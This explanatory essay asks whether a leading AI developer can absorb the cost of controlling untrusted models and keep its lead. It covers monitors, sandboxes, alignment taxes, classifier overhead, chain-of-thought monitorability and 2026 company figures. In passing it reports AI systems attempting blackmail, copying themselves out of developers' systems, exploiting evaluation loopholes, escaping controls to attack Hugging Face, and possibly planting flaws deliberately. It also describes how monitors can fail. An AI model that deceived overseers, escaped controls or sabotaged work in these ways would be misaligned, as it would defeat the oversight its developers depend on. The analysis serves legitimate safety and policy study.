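# Whether a leading AI developer can pay for control and keep its lead

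## What control costs, and what a lead is

AI control is the practice of running a capable AI model under measures meant to keep its use safe even if the model is trying to cause harm. Developers monitor what the model does, restrict what it can reach, and have people or other models review its work. This takes computing power, staff and time. Several companies compete to build the most capable models, so a rival that skips control might catch up with a leader that uses it. Whether that happens depends on how much of these resources control takes and how far ahead the leader is.

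### Control and alignment

In alignment research, developers try to train a model to have the right goals. Control is for cases where alignment has failed or nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates the safeguards that training builds into a model from external ones that monitor and constrain it during use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also places control after development, and it includes systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them. Both reports use "control" broadly enough to cover filters that stop a user from extracting dangerous instructions, whereas AI control in the narrower sense guards against the model itself.

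A company might use an AI agent to write code for its own systems. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot post to the internet or change files outside its project. A second model, weaker but easier to trust, monitors the agent by reading each action it proposes and the reasoning text it produces beforehand. When the monitor flags an action, the system blocks it and an engineer reviews it. This arrangement doesn't depend on the agent having good intentions, but it does depend on the monitor recognising harmful actions. That becomes harder as the capability gap widens, which is the difference in ability between the monitored model and the people or models watching it.

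An untrusted model is one capable enough to do serious harm whose good intentions nobody has established. Developers use such models partly because testing cannot easily settle whether a model's intentions are good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that in controlled experiments, models have under specific circumstances attempted blackmail and tried to copy themselves out of their developers' systems. These results make it hard for a developer to rule out that a model has bad intentions in ordinary work, though they do not establish that any particular model does.

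The models' work is also valuable. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone outside gets them, and in 2026 this includes using them to build new models and automate safety evaluation. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, so he wants AI systems to do much of the safety research. A developer that refused to use any model it could not vouch for would lose that labour too.

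### Overhead, and what a rival pays

Usefulness is how much of the intended work gets done, compared with the same model used without control. If an agent finishes 100 coding tasks a week without a monitor and 92 with one, its usefulness is 92%. Control overhead is everything the developer gives up or spends on control. Here that means the eight unfinished tasks, the monitor's computing, the engineer's hours and any delay. The type of overhead depends on the measure. Content filters need extra computing, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note, while human review is limited by how fast people can decide, and a sandbox rules out some tasks that require acting directly in the world.

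The older literature has a similar idea, called the alignment tax or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. In the best case the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. Control cannot quite reach zero, because any monitor uses some computing.

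For competition, the leader's control overhead matters less than its net overhead, which is that overhead minus what a rival loses to its own control and to the accidents that weak control causes. Suppose control reduces the leader's output by a tenth, and the rival loses a twentieth of its output to lighter checks and to repairing the damage after an agent deletes a customer's database. The net overhead is then a twentieth. It could be negative if the rival's accidents were bad enough.

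It is unclear how much this should reassure a leader. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point to nuclear energy and space shuttles, where conspicuous incidents set back adoption, and describe safety concerns as a leading bottleneck to the adoption of AI agents. But an accident that frightens every company's customers slows careful developers as well as careless ones. Only damage confined to the rival reduces net overhead.

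### Three forms of cost

A lead is the time, in months, that a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. If the leader has a model in October that its nearest rival will match in April, the lead is six months. Both companies keep improving, so a lead can hold steady for years while the models improve a great deal. A lead can also shrink without any mistake by the leader if rivals fast-follow, which means progressing more cheaply by copying or learning from what the leader has released or shown to work.

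Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written with OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors in mind, divides the cost of alignment into lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment. The costs of control divide in a similar way, but much of the work done under control is the developer's own research, so control can also slow the developer's progress.

Some overhead is a steady share of computing or output. Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it: if a model has to attempt every task twice, with the better answer kept, the overhead is 100%. A developer with this kind of overhead on its commercial products charges more or earns less. It can still release its next model on schedule, so its lead shrinks only indirectly, when lower revenue means fewer chips and researchers later.

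A slower rate of research works differently because the loss accumulates. If reviewers hold up each experiment that an AI agent proposes, or the developer keeps its agents away from the most sensitive code, each day's loss looks small, but the rival catches up a little every week for as long as the restriction lasts. The effect could be much stronger under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, because a delay in the next model also delays the research that model would do.

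A developer can also stop training or withhold a model until it has better safeguards. If the rival keeps working at full speed and learns nothing from the leader, each month of waiting shortens the lead by a month. The loss is smaller if the leader's other projects continue during the pause, or if the rival depends on the leader's releases and runs out of things to copy. Delays can also get shorter with practice. Leike recalls that alignment training for GPT-3 took about nine months, and that OpenAI later needed about three to produce a fairly good model because it could reuse data and code. He adds that this will not help once models become so capable that the old techniques stop working on them.

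Which form of disadvantage hurts a developer most depends on the kind of race. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. In one of its scenarios, a system passes a threshold and then improves extremely fast inside a single company. Date decides almost everything there, so a project whose system arrives 100 days later loses even if the system is twice as capable at half the price. In another scenario, AI agents take over the world economy gradually over several decades, and a permanent disadvantage in price or quality matters much more than a late arrival. Kokotajlo offers these scenarios as illustrations and does not claim they are the most likely. They show that a single percentage is a poor summary of how much control sets a developer back, since a three-month pause could matter little in the gradual scenario but lose the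 race in the fast one.

### The argument that a leader can afford control

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Control overhead is small today.
2. It stays small as models grow far more capable.
3. What remains is less than the lead can absorb.

If all three hold, a leading developer can run untrusted models under control and stay in front, without any agreement from its rivals.

One reason for optimism is that developers need not apply expensive measures everywhere. In *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), Ozzie Gooen argues that if fewer than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk, a developer could reserve costly, specialised agents for those tasks and keep the average overhead low. The standard objection is that competitors who don't pay a large safety tax will undercut any company that does, but Gooen replies that this assumes a uniform tax on every action. This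 seems right, though the developer would still have to identify the risky tasks. People already get past safeguards by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, and a model trying to cause harm might do the same with its own work.

How large a performance tax is tolerable also depends on what the controlled model is used for. Leike thinks a tax that would ruin a commercial product could be tolerable in automated safety research, where the model doesn't have to compete for customers. In his example, the computing for a safety project would cost 1% as much as developing a new AI system. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer might well pay. He considers even a hundredfold tax acceptable for such work, depending on the numbers. Delay is harder to accept, because safety research is of little use if it arrives after the dangerous model.

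The pessimistic argument is that overhead won't stay small, or that the lead can't absorb it, even if today's measurements are correct. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the safety tax as varying with a technology's capability level, so a low overhead today is one point on a curve. The curve might fall towards zero after some level, which is what solving the problem would look like, or it might stay flat, leaving developers with a constant fractional overhead indefinitely. It might also climb steeply at the capability levels where the stakes are highest.

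There are good reasons to fear that the overhead of control will rise. Many control schemes rely on weaker systems overseeing stronger ones, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that the main techniques for this might not scale to superhuman systems. They add that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems now doing the overseeing. If a weak monitor can no longer judge what it reads, the developer has to add overhead by slowing the model down, handing more of its work to people, or forbidding whole classes of task.

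Even if the overhead of control rises, whether a developer keeps its lead also depends on how long the lead is and whether the overhead takes the form of money or delay. People often discuss overhead and the length of the lead separately. A developer two years ahead could accept a large overhead and still be first, but even a modest overhead could exceed a very short lead. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer uses its head start to slow down and spend more time on safety without falling behind. He notes that the developer has only as much time as its lead gives it, which might not be much if everyone is racing. After that, it must either continue with less safety or do what he calls dropping out of the race, which means accepting that others will go ahead.

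### Three senses of losing

People who say control would make a developer lose may mean quite different outcomes. The mildest is falling behind in sales. Customers of AI models can switch suppliers easily, and Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He concedes that the products also differed in other ways. A company that falls behind in sales may still have the best research and the strongest unreleased model.

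A developer loses its technical lead when a rival's best model matches or passes its own, but it need not lose its customers too. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report on whether an early lead compounds or erodes, discusses the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when a Chinese company working under American export controls appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Many observers concluded that competitors would always converge. The report distinguishes convergence in capability from convergence in economic outcomes, because a rival can match a model without matching the business, data centres or customer base behind it.

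The gravest outcome is a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that others can no longer catch up with its holder or resist it. A company or state would have one if it could disable every competitor's data centres while keeping its own safe from retaliation. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position strong enough for complete world domination. The entry adds that what counts as decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. No fixed number of months is therefore decisive, and whether a six-month lead is enough may depend on whether defences keep pace with each new model.

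A developer can fall behind in sales or technology without any rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo paraphrases a common view that nobody will ever gain one, because other projects will always be only slightly less powerful and coalitions will form against the front-runner. He disputes that conclusion. But as that view implies, for a developer to gain such an advantage, its small lead would have to grow faster than others could copy it, for example through recursive self-improvement, or it would have to strike before the others could combine.

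A leader may have good reason to fear being overtaken even where a decisive edge is unlikely. If the new front-runner runs untrusted models without control, those models could do serious harm whatever the front-runner intends. Carlsmith argues more generally that when a cautious actor drops out of the race, those who remain still pose the risks it wanted to avoid.

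## What small experiments measure and what they leave out

The argument that control overhead is small today rests largely on laboratory tests. Researchers who test control on small coding tasks have often found that it modestly reduces usefulness, measured as the ratio of tasks completed with control to tasks completed without it. This ratio is hard to interpret unless the researchers also state how much harm the control would prevent.

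### A percentage at a stated level of safety

Suppose an agent completes 500 coding tasks when nobody checks its work. Its developer then adds a monitor that scores each task for suspicion and blocks any task above a threshold. With a lenient threshold, nearly all the honest work gets through, but so does some sabotage. A stricter threshold stops more sabotage and blocks more harmless work. With invented numbers, the trade-off might look like this:

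| Sabotage attempts stopped | Tasks completed, out of 500 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 490 | 98% |
| 95% | 460 | 92% |
| 99% | 375 | 75% |
| 99.9% | 200 | 40% |

All four rows describe the same agent and the same monitor, so a researcher could truthfully report that control costs 2% or that it costs 60%. Real trade-offs may be much milder or much more severe than this one. Which row matters depends on how much damage a single success could do. A company might accept the first row for an agent that edits its marketing pages, but want the last row for an agent that can change the code used to train its next model.

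The developer could also have an engineer check the 125 tasks that the monitor blocks in the third row, instead of discarding them. If the engineer clears nearly all of them, usefulness returns to almost 100%. But at 20 minutes a task, the checks take about 42 hours, a full working week, and a test that counts only completed tasks leaves out that time.

### What the percentage omits

Staff time is hard to save on reviews. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an AI system more than they should. A reviewer who approves every flagged action within ten seconds uses little staff time but probably adds little safety. Reviews also delay the agent's work. If an engineer needs 20 minutes for a check but only gets to it the next morning, the agent waits overnight, yet a coding test would still count the task as completed.

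Control also needs engineers to build the monitor, connect it to the company's tools and retest it when the model changes. Researchers running an experiment do this once, for one set of tasks, and the percentage doesn't include their salaries.

Short tests don't show how much false alarms disrupt long tasks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's newer filter against misuse refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. If an agent faced the same rate at every step, and each alarm were independent, it would meet at least one false alarm in about 5% of 100-step tasks and 39% of 1,000-step tasks. In practice false alarms cluster in certain kinds of work, so they would interrupt fewer tasks than this. For a control monitor, though, the affected work might well be computer security or changes to training code, where delays would hurt an AI developer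 most. The damage also depends on whether the agent can try again within seconds or has to wait for a person.

Small experiments also leave out the work that a developer never lets the agent attempt. Researchers choose tasks that the agent can do inside the test environment, so restricting its access to other systems does not lower its measured usefulness. Suppose the agent completes 460 of the 500 tasks in a test, and the company has another 100 tasks that the agent could do only with access to live systems. If the company forbids that access, the agent completes 460 of 600 tasks, and its usefulness is 77% instead of the 92% measured in the test.

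The effect on research speed is harder to measure in a test because the tasks are usually separate. In research, one experiment often determines the next, so a day's wait can delay everything that follows. Two forms of control that each reduce usefulness to 92% could therefore slow research by different amounts, if one blocks eight unimportant tasks in every hundred and the other blocks eight results that the rest of the team is waiting for. Safety research might also face a disproportionate number of false alarms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that developers can inadvertently hinder useful safety research when they cut off suspicious users, and an agent that studies dangerous behaviour inside a company could easily look suspicious too.

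Some omissions make control look more expensive than it is. A monitor that reads an agent's code will sometimes catch an ordinary bug or an accidental deletion, and the time this saves should count in its favour. Researchers running a quick experiment also have little reason to make their monitor efficient, whereas a company running one on millions of actions has a strong reason to.

### How engineering cut the cost of misuse filters

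Anthropic's misuse classifiers show how much efficiency can improve. These models check conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured the first version on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample, so the true increase could easily be somewhat higher or lower. For the computing figure, the researchers assumed an efficient implementation, such as one that reuses calculations on text the classifier has already read.

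That version replaced a prototype. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the paper, the prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing. The updated version used less computing and was about as robust in synthetic tests. The human attacks were on the prototype and the 23.7% overhead is the updated version's, so the two results together don't describe the overhead and safety of a single system.

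Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided this problem by reporting cost and robustness for each of four systems. They set the computing overhead of the earlier filters at 100 and paid people to look for serious vulnerabilities:

| System | Computing overhead | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
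| Single classifier that reads request and response together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged exchanges | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for flagged exchanges | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first change halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities and raised the overhead by half. If the team had stopped there, its results would have suggested that better safety requires much more overhead. The team then had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to a larger one. Together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, this cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4 while keeping the vulnerability rate almost the same.

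The last system replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers that the guarded model already produces. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how little computation this takes with Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. A probe on one of its larger models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate model would need about 8 billion. When the researchers ran the full system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier.

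Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%, though such percentages also depend on how much compute the guarded model uses. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison the earlier filters refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

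The 1% figure leaves out the labour that brought the computing cost down. The paper has 29 authors, and attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. A large company can spread the cost of that labour over an enormous number of conversations, but a control monitor for a few hundred internal agents would have far less use to spread it over.

Misuse filters differ from control in other ways too, and most of these differences suggest that control will cost more. The filters look for a few dangerous subjects that seldom come up in ordinary conversation, so a cheap check can clear almost 95% of the traffic. Sabotage in a company's code has no distinctive subject. The same changed line could be harmless in one program and disastrous in another, so a monitor might have to send much more of the work for an expensive check.

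Control also has to guard against a different adversary. Anthropic argues that an attacker who can trick a model into a harmful answer will find it much harder to manipulate the internal states that the probe reads. When the model itself is untrusted, those internal states belong to the suspected adversary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that current methods for detecting deception from a model's internal computations are not robust or reliable. A developer might therefore hesitate to use a probe for control, and without it, the overhead in the table is about eight times higher.

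Cunningham and colleagues count a vulnerability as serious only if an attack obtains sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. This is sensible for misuse, since someone trying to build a weapon needs many answers. But sabotage by a model might need to succeed only once to damage the developer, so control may have to meet a stricter and more expensive safety standard.

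### The cost of readable reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines a safeguard closer to control. Many current models reason in a written chain of thought before they answer or act. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitoring this text worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final answers. Such monitoring works only if the text shows what the model is really doing, and OpenAI also looked at what a developer would give up to keep the text informative.

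OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, using about 100 times as much computing for the initial training of the largest as for the smallest. It then trained each model further on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model reasons. It measured capability by the average pass rate on three standard tests, and monitorability by 13 evaluations of how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model had cheated on a task.

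A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that the smaller model could reach comparable capability and be easier to monitor, but needed more computing for each answer. If the developer instead used that extra computing for longer reasoning from the large model, the large model would be slightly more capable than the smaller one but harder to monitor. OpenAI calls both the extra computing and the lost capability a "monitorability tax", and it describes the loss of capability as small.

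I would not rely much on the exact size of this tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be chance, and one mid-sized model fell well off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the tasks used in training. More importantly for a race, OpenAI did not consider how long the answers take. If a smaller model takes longer because it reasons at greater length, the tax could be small in capability but much larger in time.

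The study compares models at one stage of development, so it cannot show engineering lowering the cost, as the classifier results do. In a preliminary result, monitorability improved when OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their answers and let the monitor read the new reasoning, especially where the original reasoning had been brief. A developer could save computing by asking such questions only about answers that need a closer look, much as Anthropic did by sending only flagged conversations to its larger classifier. It is less certain that reasoning will stay readable as models grow.

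### From a small test to a company

Small tests probably predict the computing needed for monitoring better than they predict anything else they measure. If a company's agents produce similar amounts of text per task, the monitor will have a similar amount to read, and the classifier results suggest that engineers can often monitor that text with less computing than the first experiment used. Small tests can also usefully compare two forms of control on the same tasks, provided that both reach the same level of safety. If one blocks twice as much honest work as the other in the test, it will probably be more disruptive in a company doing similar work.

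A usefulness of 92% means that a company using control gets 92% as much research done only if its work resembles the test, its reviewers cost nothing and it forbids no tasks that the test left out. The true share could be higher or lower, since reviewers and restrictions reduce it while better engineering and caught mistakes raise it. Concluding that the company's lead shrinks by 8% is an even bigger mistake, because the effect on a lead depends on whether control takes money, slows research or halts it.

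A developer could learn more by running a trial on its own work. It could assign similar projects to teams with and without control, then compare how long the projects take from start to finish. It would also need to record the reviewers' hours and every access request it denied.

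## What companies report paying for control

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on the burden that safeguards placed on their own research. These figures are rougher than laboratory results because they come from ordinary operations, with no matching team working without control. But they include work that small experiments leave out, such as moving staff between teams and rebuilding the systems on which research runs.

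In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked their way out of their controls and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026). In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its most capable model, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning that it could find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI tightened the safeguards on its research after each discovery, and on 18 August it partly disclosed the cost.

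### Computing

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce text or actions, as opposed to adjusting it. OpenAI adds that the amount varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, so some work probably takes much more computing to monitor.

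The 20% is a share of only part of OpenAI's computing. The monitoring rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well each attempt scored. Only the attempts are inference. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson told The Register the figure reflects internal research, so it doesn't describe customers' use.

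Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing, 40 of them for inference that such a rule covers. Monitoring then takes 8 units, or 8% of the total. OpenAI did not give the real proportion.

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Anthropic's misuse filter also works in stages, but OpenAI's monitoring costs about twenty times as much relative to the work it covers.

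Part of the difference probably comes from the task. A misuse filter can often judge a single exchange, whereas an investigator looking for data theft may have to read hours of an agent's work to tell whether one step was harmless. But OpenAI's system is new, and engineering might reduce its overhead, as it did for Anthropic's filter, which started at a similar level. OpenAI did not state what share of harmful actions the monitoring catches, so outsiders cannot compare the 20% with a laboratory result at a known level of safety.

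Even if monitoring adds only a constant percentage to the cost of running agents, the bill can become large as use grows. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, bases the estimate in its title on what OpenAI researchers' use of agents would cost at customer prices. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. If monitoring added 20%, it would cost about $120 a day for the median researcher, and about $1,900 a day after four more monthly doublings.

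A rival would presumably use more agents too, so the share of computing spent on monitoring matters more for the race than the dollar figure. That share rises if the number of monitored agents grows faster than the company's supply of chips. In the example above, if monitored inference grew from 40 units to 60 and the total stayed at 100, monitoring would take 12 units instead of 8.

According to The Deep View, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that slowing down had redirected a significant amount of computing and researchers to alignment research and monitoring. This overlaps with the 20%, since both include monitoring, but it goes beyond control because it also includes alignment research.

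### Staff and human approval

When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The staff cost depends mostly on how often alarms go off, which OpenAI did not disclose. If two people from each of the three teams spent half an hour on every alarm, ten alarms a week would take 30 hours, less than one full-time job. A hundred would take 300 hours, or seven to eight full-time jobs. Someone also has to be on call at night, because training runs continue overnight.

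False alarms cause little delay under this rule because the agent can keep working while the teams decide, but letting it continue is somewhat less safe. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity, so an agent might have about an hour before anyone stops it. A stricter system could block each suspicious step until a person reviewed it, but then the agent would have to wait at every false alarm.

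Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions in advance would probably take much more staff time. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or nearly 25 hours of agents' work for each researcher's eight-hour day. If agents asked for permission once per hour of work and each request took two minutes, a researcher would spend about 50 minutes a day on approvals, roughly a tenth of the working day. With ten agent-workdays for every human one, approvals would take 2 hours and 40 minutes a day.

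OpenAI's researchers already intervene often in their agents' work for reasons other than control. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI presents this as a sign of how much steering the agents still need. A developer with no control measures would have to do the same steering, so counting it as control overhead would overstate the overhead of human approval.

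Steering might even reduce the time staff spend on approvals, because a researcher who stops to correct an agent's plan can approve its next few steps at the same time. As agents improve and need less help, this saving will shrink, and more approvals will interrupt people purely for safety. A developer can avoid many of these approvals with a good sandbox, since it has less reason to check each command if the agent cannot reach the internet or another team's files. It then pays for engineering in place of some staff time.

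Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in the months before December 2026, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining (the initial training of a model on a very large body of data) and inference. It was also moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report.

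These employees would otherwise have helped to build more capable models or run them more cheaply, so transferring them could affect Anthropic's lead more directly than hiring the same number of new safety staff would. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of Anthropic's research effort was moved without knowing how large the employees' former teams were. The transfers also cover work other than control, including strengthening protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and reviewing training data and environments to improve alignment. Protecting the weights makes it harder for a rival to steal a model, which would help to preserve a lead even if the model were perfectly trustworthy.

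### One-off engineering

OpenAI says stronger security for research has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some needed further changes first.

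Engineers also had to separate risky work from the internet, remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduce standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active when nobody needs them. Researchers in a small experiment avoid most of this work because they can build the sandbox before they start, while a company has to change systems that many teams already depend on.

OpenAI published figures on how one of these restrictions affected its use of chips. From 7 August, Astra could run only in more secure environments. In the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in that work, and that total use fell by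 about 2%.

The restriction therefore left few chips idle, but it cut work on the most capable models by more than half. How much research OpenAI lost depends on how useful the substitute experiments were. Researchers may have lost little if they could test the same idea on an older model, but the substitutes were a poor replacement for studying abilities that only Astra had. The starting point was also unusual, because most Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August had gone to testing the new safety and security measures.

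The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* presents the reallocation as a sign that such a restriction achieves little, since the computing was used for something else. The same flexibility is reassuring to a leader worried about its rivals, because a company that can redirect its chips within a week loses less from a restriction on one model than the 59.2% suggests.

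Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The count is a poor measure of the effort involved, because an issue might take five minutes to fix or several weeks. Some of the fixes would be worth making even if the company had no untrusted models, since they protect it from human attackers.

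AI may make this kind of engineering cheaper. To improve security, Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own where it can, and it says Claude has sped up the work. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. But if those models are untrusted, the developer has to monitor them while they build its defences, and any flaw they leave on purpose could be hard to find.

Calling these costs "one-off" may also be too optimistic. OpenAI tightened its research environments after the incident in July, then had to move Astra's work into more secure ones a few weeks later, once it had evidence of a more dangerous capability. If each big advance in capability requires another rebuild, the engineering becomes a recurring cost of keeping the lead.

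Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face incident, though nobody outside the company knows the total. Better control might have avoided this cost. If a rival had to pay such a cost and a careful leader did not, the leader's net overhead would be lower.

### Waiting

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capability, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on more capable successors. During that time, it can still use the model for security and safety research if it has established that the model is safe to use internally. Mynavi News describes the rule as a trial, meant to give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build the next one.

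In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive presents the company's measures as first steps towards legislation he proposes. The waiting period in that legislation would be longer than the company's, at about 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it.

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days because the researchers can still use the previous model. The Straits Times cites findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. On that estimate, giving up all AI help for 14 days would set Anthropic back by about a week. The rule withholds only the new model's additional help, so the actual delay is probably shorter. It is shorter still if Anthropic would have spent part of that time testing the model anyway.

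How much a wait slows a company also depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finished three frontier models a year, 14-day waits would cover 42 days, or about 12% of the year. Waits of 60 to 90 days would cover about half to three-quarters of it. With a new model every two months, a 60-day wait would always keep the company one model behind in its own capability research. Anthropic's voluntary rule binds only Anthropic, whereas a law would make its rivals wait too.

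OpenAI's security work also caused delays. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so, as with Anthropic's exemption, the delay fell more heavily on capabilities research. This protects the research that a lead is supposed to allow time for, but it slows the work that keeps the developer ahead.

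### Why the figures do not add up to a total

| Kind of cost | Reported figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | OpenAI: about 20% of monitored inference | Monitoring of internal research |
| Computing | OpenAI: Astra-class allocation down 59.2% in a week, mostly offset by other models | Restrictions on one class of model |
| Computing | Fortune: $4–15 million, estimated by outside experts | Investigating an accident |
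| Staff | OpenAI: 30 minutes to clear or pause a serious alert | Human review |
| Staff | Mynavi News: dozens of Anthropic employees moved, over 100 more moving | Security, alignment and other safety work |
| One-off engineering | OpenAI: "great cost and delays" | Isolation and other security work |
| One-off engineering | The Straits Times: over 18,000 issues fixed at Anthropic | Security, including against human attackers |
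| Waiting | The Straits Times: 14 days for each new frontier model at Anthropic | Capability research with that model |

Several of these entries describe the same loss in different units, so adding them would count it twice. For example, Astra's lost share of chips and the delay to its workloads both result from OpenAI's tighter security. Anthropic's losses also overlap. It postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that the delay helped it move people to security and fix the 18,000 issues. Employees who move from a pretraining team also give up less pretraining work if the next run isn't due to start for several weeks.

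Other burdens do add to one another. OpenAI's 20% covers the computing for its monitors, but not the time people spend answering the alerts. Computing and staff time have no common unit, however, and which is the greater burden might depend on whether a company is shorter of chips or experienced engineers.

Apart from the experts' estimate for the investigation, all these figures come from the companies themselves, which have reasons both to overstate and to understate the cost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices. A company that attracts staff with its caution benefits if its sacrifices look large. If he is right about recruitment, some safeguards also offset part of their cost by attracting staff, and none of the figures above subtracts that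 benefit. Anthropic also has a reason to understate the cost, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and investors would rather hear that safety costs little.

OpenAI previously promised 20% of its computing to a team working on the alignment of much more capable AI. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that the company never fulfilled the promise and declined the team's requests for computing. That 20% was a research budget, unrelated to the present figure for monitoring, but outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people with inside knowledge spoke to a journalist. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators with that sort of access could also check what resources the safeguards use.

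## Whether overhead stays small for far more capable models

The laboratory results and the companies' figures describe models that existed by 2026. The optimistic argument also depends on control overhead staying small for far more capable models. Overhead could rise because people review no faster than before, trusted monitors fall behind the models they monitor, reasoning becomes harder to read, or some of the work is so new that nobody knows how to check it.

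### People who review at the same speed

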